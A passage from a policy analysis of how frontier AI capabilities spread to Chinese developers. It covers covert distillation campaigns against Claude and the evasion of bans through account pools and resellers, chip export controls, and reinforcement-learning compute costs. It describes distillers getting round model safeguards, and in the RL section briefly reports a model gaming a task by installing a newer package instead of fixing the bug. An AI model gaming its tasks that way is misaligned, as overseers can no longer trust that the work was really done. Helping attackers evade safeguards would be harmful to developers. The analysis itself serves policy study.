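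Anti-distillation terms bind only people who accept them. A laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller has not agreed to the terms, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime obtained Claude transcripts in this way. OpenAI's business terms already included an anti-distillation clause by June 2025, a month before Moonshot released Kimi K2, and follower laboratories have kept pace since then.

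### What a company can do about a breach

A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and it can sue for damages. To recover damages, it would have to identify the person behind the account, prove a loss and collect the award. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and distillers reach the model through intermediaries and false identities. The defendant might therefore be a shell company with no assets, and Chinese courts may not enforce an American judgment.

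Copyright would let a developer pursue people who never accepted its terms, but developers have given up most of their claim. OpenAI's customers own their output, and the company assigns them its rights in it, "if any", according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic does much the same. The words "if any" reflect doubt that such rights exist, because American copyright protects only works with a human author, and text written by a model may have no copyright owner. The developers have also defended their own training on other people's writing as fair use, so if they sued, they would have to explain why training on their models' writing is different.

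Trade-secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, but only against people who obtain it by improper means. Answers sold to millions of customers are not secret, and American law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to discover how a product works. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for protection, since developers work hard to conceal them and distillers often use false identities to get them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument.

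Fraud is easier to establish. Anthropic says distillers' networks use stolen credit cards and API keys, which is a crime whatever happens to the outputs. Distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters noted in its November article in Khaleej Times.

### Campaigns that developers have detected

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic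 to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers. It named seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them, over different periods. The last column divides each total by the number of days in its period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
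| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals add up to about 190 million, which press reports rounded to nearly 200 million. Moonshot's total use of Claude was higher than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high.

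In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. The Business Times reports that OpenAI has since made accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot.

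### What the counts measure

Anthropic's figures are good evidence that Chinese laboratories use Claude on a large scale and that bans alone do not stop them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The figures are much weaker evidence of how much the laboratories learned from it.

One problem with counting exchanges is that some teach a model more than others. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June, but most of them were requests to tidy up material that Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and Anthropic is sure only that Moonshot saved some of them for training.

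The volume of exchanges is also a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model. Z.ai had one of the smallest totals, yet the US standards agency NIST identified its model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to the report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee. Alibaba's total was more than 40 times as large, but its Qwen models did not lead the open-weight field in 2026. Alibaba may have had far more data than it could use. If its exchanges were as long as Nathan Lambert assumed for the February campaigns, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 70 times the 20 billion that his team used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

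The number of exchanges a company reports also depends on how many it identifies. If distillers send 100 million requests and the company identifies a fifth of them, it reports 20 million. If they then send 60 million and it identifies half, it reports 30 million. The reported number has risen by 50% while the actual number has fallen by 40%.

In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, it reported 151 million exchanges for May to July. Both counts could be complete only if Alibaba averaged at least two million exchanges a day through June and July. That is possible, since its daily peak was nearly three million, but Anthropic may instead have found traffic in September that it had missed in June.

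Distillers can make themselves hard to recognise by spreading requests over many accounts. Moonshot sent its forwarded requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 requests per account in ten days, which an ordinary customer might easily send. At Alibaba's peak, each account sent about 850 requests a day.

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence for distillation. Anthropic has described its evidence but has not published the logs, which contain other people's private data. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel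 agencies warn* (2026). The advisory makes the accusations more credible, but the public cannot tell how much the agencies relied on the companies' own findings.

The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and not just a supplement to it, CyberScoop reported. That went further than Anthropic, which had said in February that Chinese progress depended on distillation "in significant part". Counts of exchanges are not enough to determine which claim is right.

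### The weakest provider

A developer's safeguards achieve little if a comparable model from another company is easier to distil. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and safeguards at two of them raise the cost of a useful training example from $1 to $100. A distiller can buy from the third company for $1. The price rises only when the third company adds similar safeguards, or when its model falls behind the distiller's own.

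Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic did not name, because they judged both less protected. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers. GLM-5.3 still came close to Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

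The episode also shows that a company's older models can undermine the safeguards on its newest one. Anthropic protected its newest model while still selling an older one that could do part of the same work. To close this route, a developer would have to add the same safeguards to its older models or retire them, which would somewhat inconvenience the customers who use them.

Moonshot has also reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. A person who described the move to Reuters said the two companies' latest releases had made them attractive sources. Safeguards may still slow a company that has to switch, because it must rebuild its methods around a new teacher model that may be weaker.

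Some resellers of Claude make the problem worse by saving their customers' conversations and selling them to laboratories. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Tom Uren doubts in Lawfare that the US government can defeat a whole market of this kind (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

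Developers can reduce unauthorised distillation by acting together. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the White House has promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer. The Frontier Model Forum has published a list of common distillation methods and targets so that companies can develop shared norms. The Forum treats distillation as authorised if a company distils its own models or an open model's licence permits it. The list helps companies recognise the same attacks, but does not oblige them to bear the cost of blocking them.

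### Accusations against Moonshot

The US government's most specific public claim came from White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who said Moonshot distilled Fable. Moonshot disputes that distillation explains Kimi K3.

Anthropic's September account supports part of what Kratsios said. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, but says that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus. The only attempt on Fable that it describes is Z.ai's. The June export order also cut off every Fable customer for up to four weeks shortly before Moonshot announced K3. That left Moonshot little time to use Fable's answers, although developers can add such data late in training. The government may have information that Anthropic did not publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable.

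### Threats of sanctions

On July 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese firms' covert distillation crossed into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. An article in Just Security argues that Washington should respond in stages, using existing legal powers. H.R. 8283, a bill in Congress aimed at distillation, will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

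The Commerce Department does not appear to have listed any developer for distillation. On November 23 it listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, citing the risk that Apex would divert restricted chips rather than distillation, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported that Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted chips.

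Z.ai's record suggests that adding a company to the Entity List would not have a large effect. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025, before any of these accusations, and 17 months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model in the world. The list restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so a listing would do little to stop a laboratory that gets access through false accounts. Treasury sanctions could go further by barring Americans from doing business with a company at all. That might drive away foreign customers and investors and make distillation less attractive.

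China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique in AI development, according to Khaleej Times. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, which suggests that the threats have at least made them cautious.

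### Whether American developers should distil too

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academic researchers routinely distil the major companies' models. The objection is to distilling models covertly, on a huge scale and against the owner's terms.

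Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued in September that American open-weight developers should be allowed to distil too. Anti-distillation terms restrict these companies most, because an American start-up is much easier to identify and sue than a Chinese laboratory using a reseller. Some American open releases build on Chinese models, so American developers may already be using skills distilled from Claude or GPT, but only after a Chinese company has published them.

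Permitting distillation would probably speed diffusion, since it would add publishers of strong models at little cost. It would also weaken the leading developers' reason to spend heavily on new capabilities and could put dangerous capabilities into models that anyone can download. A narrower permission, covering only older models or excluding cyber and biological skills, would avoid some of these problems.

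### What would show an effect

The terms are almost no evidence that diffusion is slowing, since a new clause would not stop anyone who already ignores the old one. Counts of bans and exchanges are only slightly better evidence. Anthropic could make its counts more useful by applying its latest detection methods to its old logs, so that better detection could not explain a rise. The price of resold access to Claude, where resellers advertise it, would also be a helpful check, because effective bans should raise it.

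Better evidence would come from the followers' models. The safeguards would seem to be working if flagships arrived late or fell further behind on skills that are hard to learn without a teacher model. The first evidence of this kind is the delays that anonymous sources described at Z.ai and Moonshot.

Alibaba is a separate test of the bans' effect, because Anthropic says Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were trained on Claude's reasoning. Qwen4-Max ranks ninth on Arena's list for building web pages, which shows no obvious damage, but Alibaba could have trained it on material collected before the bans. The next Qwen flagship will have to rely more on new data. If that model slipped while Alibaba still had enough chips, it would be a stronger sign that the bans are having an effect.

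## Export controls on chips and on rented computing power

A developer that loses access to stronger models can do more of the work itself if it has enough chips. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use. For most of that time, its controls covered where the chips went. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 also covers who uses chips outside China.

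### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. BIS introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The table lists the main changes since then.

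| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to export the strongest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China |
| October 2023 | BIS adds the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, and covers Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
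| January 2025 | BIS tells chip manufacturers to check whose designs they are making, and issues the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforces |
| April–August 2025 | The government requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then agrees to grant them |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

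Export rules can be a poor guide to the supply of chips. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Exporters had to accept a volume cap and third-party testing and, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, list any remote users from China and several other countries. The written rules were much looser, but US officials said in July 2026 that exports of H200s to China had been minimal.

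### How Chinese developers kept getting computing power

Chips bought before a control takes effect keep working for years. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until BIS extended its rule in late 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s.

Others got chips through smuggling. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, over suspicions that it diverted chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

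Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). Operators built data centres there and sold computing time to Chinese companies over the internet. BIS had advised that its regulations covered only goods, software and technology, not services such as providing computing capacity.

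Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo in 2024 after a component it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The checks BIS imposed on manufacturers in January 2025 targeted this route, and the November 2026 rule narrows it further by requiring licences that depend on who designed the chip. These checks still do not cover factories inside China.

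### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the sender knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or any of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

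BIS still regulates goods rather than services, so it applies the rule through the chips. An operator that already has chips and starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs authorisation, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The requirement also applies to renting through an intermediary. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers in other countries that train models for a Chinese company.

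Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not provide that information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the prohibited use. A supplier that cannot resolve the doubt would therefore need a licence or have to give up the sale.

The only exception covers computing power that a company uses only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. But an operator may struggle to tell what a customer runs on rented chips, so the exception could become a loophole.

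The rule also requires licences for shipments of any amount of computing power to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia seems to have reacted before BIS could decide many applications. Within a week of the rule taking effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to The Business Times.

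Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) stresses that applying by then is not enough. Operators that continue without a licence would "face future export restrictions", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator that needs more American chips would probably give up its Chinese customers rather than risk that, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear.

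Export controls do not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese developer could in principle rent computing power from an American provider, although the US government could cut off that access much more easily.

### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS defines a chip's TPP as

TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. Each step counts as two operations, so dividing TPP by b gives trillions of FLOP per second. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, FLOP per second.

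An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or four racks of its GB300 system, would also exceed it.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 12 million TPP for 90 days, devotes all of it to one training run, and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed. The run would amount to

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

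The largest estimate for a Chinese training run is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer would need about 6,500 H100s to match that in 90 days, and one with only 750 would take just over two years.

Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, doubles the operations for the same TPP, which would bring the 90-day total to about a quarter of the largest run. Better use of the chips would raise it further. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A data centre at the threshold could therefore repeat that run in about five months. The rule would not prevent a Chinese developer from training a model like those of late 2024 on rented chips, but it would hinder training the largest models of 2026.

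A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, about 14 months from now a developer that stayed under the threshold could match today's largest Chinese run with 90 days of training. The threshold would therefore delay each level of capability. The rate is very uncertain. At threefold a year the delay would be about two years, and at 16-fold, MIRI's median estimate, about nine months.

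Contracts can be much larger than the threshold. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, 334 B200s would cost about $12 million a year. The $150 million Indonesian deal that Moonshot reportedly scrapped would have had to last more than 12 years to stay below the threshold.

AnJie Broad points out that the rule does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If it applies to all of them together, a data centre that rents 80 H100s to each of ten small Chinese companies needs a licence. If it applies to each customer, the same data centre could rent 700 to each without one. Data centres that work as a single pool count as one, but a developer might still rent a separate cluster below the threshold at each of nine unconnected sites. Those clusters would be useful for experiments, generating training data and serving customers, but much less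 useful for pretraining one large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS maintains that the new rule partly restates an old one. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says this requirement always covered chips in a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises anyone who broke the old rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

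The old control and the new one cover different cases.

| Chips in an overseas data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Old control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2,000 | Does not apply | Applies |
| 3,000 H100s | 2,000 | Applies | Applies |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | Applies | Does not apply |

Lawyers have doubted BIS's account of the past. The National Law Review mocked the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts those claims with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. BIS would have had less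 reason to support the bill if it already had that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

BIS has a partial answer. The words "for an entity" are broad, and its advice about computing services did not say that an exporter could ship chips to a data centre built for a Chinese tenant. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied even though it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without a valid licence, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (*BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026). Operators could reasonably have concluded that BIS would tolerate what they were doing.

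BIS and its critics disagree about whether some of the renting that helped Chinese developers before November 2026 broke an unenforced rule or used a legal gap in the controls. The chips were available either way, so the years before that date provide little evidence of what happens when the government enforces a ban on renting. The dispute may matter less to operators than to lawyers, because the risk of penalties for past deals gives operators a reason to drop large Chinese customers whatever a court might decide.

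### How much computing power Chinese developers have

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Heim and two colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful public estimate. In its dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's AI chips, and owners of Chinese clusters have reasons to keep them secret. It also counts chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents is counted as Malaysian, and the figures understate the computing power Chinese developers could use.

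Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best processor at the time had roughly three-quarters of an H100's TPP, so that many chips would equal about 150,000 H100s. That would be 200 times the threshold in the new rule, but the chips have to serve the whole Chinese market, including companies that only run models. Kessler also had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since.

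Huawei's chips have been harder to use for training than for running finished models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's processors, met repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Less than a year later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which 中华网 reported had been trained entirely on Chinese computing power. Early users' favourable impressions are weak evidence of how capable the model is, but its large training run suggests the technical problems are no longer prohibitive.

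The remaining obstacle may be the quantity of computing power. Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough for training. He expects the size of future Chinese models to depend partly on how much computing power developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have.

Chinese developers say much the same. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to a smaller training run and promised to scale up pretraining. Moonshot reportedly believes that computing capacity in China could not replace what it rents abroad. These statements are somewhat credible because companies have little reason to advertise a weakness to customers. But a chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for a disappointing or late model, and none of the companies publishes how many chips it has.

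### Two readings of 2022 to 2025

Epoch AI's averages show no clear increase in the lag after October 2022, although one might expect an increase if chip controls were slowing diffusion. This may mean that the controls failed because followers found other chips or learned to work with fewer.

Alternatively, the controls may work with a delay. In an invented example, a follower has 10,000 H100s and can't get more, while the leader grows from 25,000 in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, Pilz and colleagues' cost model implies that the follower would trail the leader by about five months in 2023 and 12 months in 2025. Freezing a follower's supply would have little visible effect at first, but the effect would grow with the leader's investment.

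No Chinese developer was in that position, because the controls never froze supply. Companies bought H800s and H20s legally for part of the period and rented stronger chips abroad. Supporters can therefore argue that the controls were never properly tried. They can also argue that without controls the lag might have been even shorter, or Chinese developers might have taken the lead, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

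The second reading, that the effect is delayed, can be used to excuse any result, because each time followers keep up, a supporter can point to another open route and ask for more time. The November rule makes the claim easier to test, since renting was the largest route that remained legal, or at least tolerated. If BIS refuses most licences, developers that depend on overseas chips should be short of computing power from late February 2027, and the models they would have trained that spring should be late or weak in the second half of the year. If Chinese open-weight models still trail by about four months at the end of 2027, supporters of the delay argument would need a new explanation.

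A shortage could also leave the best Chinese model unaffected but reduce the number of developers that can train one as good. The lag would not change, because it is set by the best publisher, but it would depend on fewer companies. This is plausible because, according to Triolo, some developers rely on overseas Nvidia chips while others have adapted to Huawei's.

### Rules as a signal

Export rules have the advantage of being public. Anyone can look up when a rule took effect and which chips it covers, often months before the rule could affect a model.

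The dates of these controls are less informative than they appear. The BIS restriction on renting computing power could be dated to November 2023 or November 2026, and existing providers may continue until February 2027. The AI Diffusion Rule had a publication date and a compliance date but never had an effect. In 2025, the government restricted the H20 and then relented within a few months.

Enforcement can also lag behind the law. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. Relations between the two governments could also affect how BIS handles the new licences, which it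 will consider case by case. US law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders may not learn the results.

The relevant measure is the total computing power that follower developers can use, wherever the chips are. It would include chips they own, chips they rent and chips that reached them illegally, adjusted for how well each kind of chip works in training. No public source adds these up. BIS will receive monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five newly controlled countries, but the reports will not show who rents the chips.

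Some indirect evidence is available. If Chinese customers have to leave Southeast Asian data centres, rental prices there should fall while prices for the same chips inside China rise. A widening gap would suggest that the rule is having an effect. Technical reports sometimes disclose the chips and hours used in a training run, as DeepSeek's V3 report did. Operators' decisions after February 17 will also be informative, particularly if a large data centre in Malaysia keeps its Chinese customers without announcing a licence.

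## Rising compute needs for reinforcement learning

A chip shortage hurts a developer more when its training methods need more computing power. Reinforcement learning (RL) was a tiny part of the cost of training a language model in 2024, but by mid-2025 at least one leading American developer appeared to be spending as much on it as on pretraining. New capabilities should spread more slowly if followers have to match that spending, but followers may avoid much of the cost if they can learn from a model that has already been through RL.

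### What one training step involves

In pretraining, a model learns something from every token it reads, but in RL it may write 100,000 tokens and get a single grade. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gives an unusually detailed account of the costs in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). At each step of training, Xiaomi gave its model 1,568 tasks and had it attempt each one 16 times. That produced about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, so a typical attempt was as long as a novel. The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

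A_i = R_i − R̄

Here R_i is the grade of attempt i and R̄ is the average grade of the 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed (grade 1) and 12 fail (grade 0), the average is 0.25, so each success has an A_i of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its A_i. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every A_i is zero and the group doesn't change the model. Xiaomi drops such groups, which wastes the computing power used on them.

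For the larger version of the model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the RL cost, adjusting the weights took 43.5%, and grading took the remaining 12.7%. Automated tests can check whether a program works, but for many tasks Xiaomi also had an AI model compare the attempts, rank the successful ones by quality and look for cheating. When Xiaomi left out this grader in a trial with the smaller Flash version, the attempts quickly grew longer and the model's progress was hard to sustain.

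Developers also have to build the tasks. A programming task needs a software project, a request, and tests that accept every correct solution and no wrong ones. Xiaomi had one agent attempt each task four times and another judge whether the test results were fair. Models also find shortcuts. One model, asked to fix a bug in an old version of a software package, installed a newer version and looked up the fix. Xiaomi had a "hack agent" search for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more.

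### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's reports show how quickly RL's share of training compute has grown. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts all post-training at 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek later published a training cost of $294,000 for R1, which it built on V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, or about 41,000 chip-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives another 100,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without human examples of reasoning. At $2 per chip-hour, the two runs would have cost $282,000, nearly all of the published figure.

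The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining V3 cost about $5.3 million, also at $2 an hour.

| Model | Spending on RL or all post-training | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $294,000 | About 5.5% |
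| Grok 4, July 2025 | Not published | About equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Not given in dollars | Over 10% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 2026 | $0.9 million | Perhaps 13% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 2026 | $2.6 million | Perhaps 21% |

The two percentages for Xiaomi are rough calculations that assume its pretraining cost as much per token as DeepSeek's did for V3, adjusted for the number of active parameters.

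American developers have mostly disclosed ratios. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart giving the model ten times the training compute of o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that the chart almost certainly refers to RL. Grok 4's entry in the table comes from Ord's reading of a chart in xAI's launch video. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies were working to raise their RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. The bottom of that range is about 100 times what Xiaomi spent on MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

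The gap in total training compute is also wide. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10^25, according to ChinaTalk. If half of Grok 4's compute went to RL, that half alone was more than ten times the largest Chinese run. Yet a year later, Kimi K3 scored higher on the ECI than any closed model from before March 2026. As of October, nobody appears to have published a training compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the current gap is unknown.

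### What extra RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate before RL, R_C is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on mathematics problems and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely followed the prediction.

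The curve implies that a follower with a fixed share of the leader's compute can nearly catch up as both use more. With B = 2, close to what the researchers measured for their best method, a run that uses C_mid gets half of the possible gain, one that uses 10 × C_mid gets 99%, and one that uses 100 × C_mid gets 99.99%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore gets only half of the possible gain when the leader uses 10 × C_mid, but 99% when the leader uses 100 × C_mid.

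This holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Leaders can avoid the ceiling by moving to larger models and harder tasks. In the same study, a larger model passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, so a follower that cannot afford to pretrain a large model may also have to spend more on RL.

Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. From the slopes in OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimates that ten times as much RL compute improves results about as much as letting a model use three times as many tokens on each problem. Early increases added little to total training compute because RL started from a low base. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. If the leader made that increase, a follower that started with a tenth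 of the leader's compute and could not get more would have a fifty-fifth.

By Ord's rule, though, the follower might make up for that tenfold increase by letting its model use three times as many tokens. The leader's extra RL would then make its model cheaper to run, but wouldn't give it an ability nobody else had. GLM-5.4 may be an example, since it used about 15 times as many tokens as a Google model in an early test.

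Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on Ord's figures, because OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 chart and there are few data points. Better methods can also raise the returns, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, where the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as a common alternative's. RL also lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any number of tokens, so a follower cannot make up for a shortage of RL on those tasks by letting its model run for longer.

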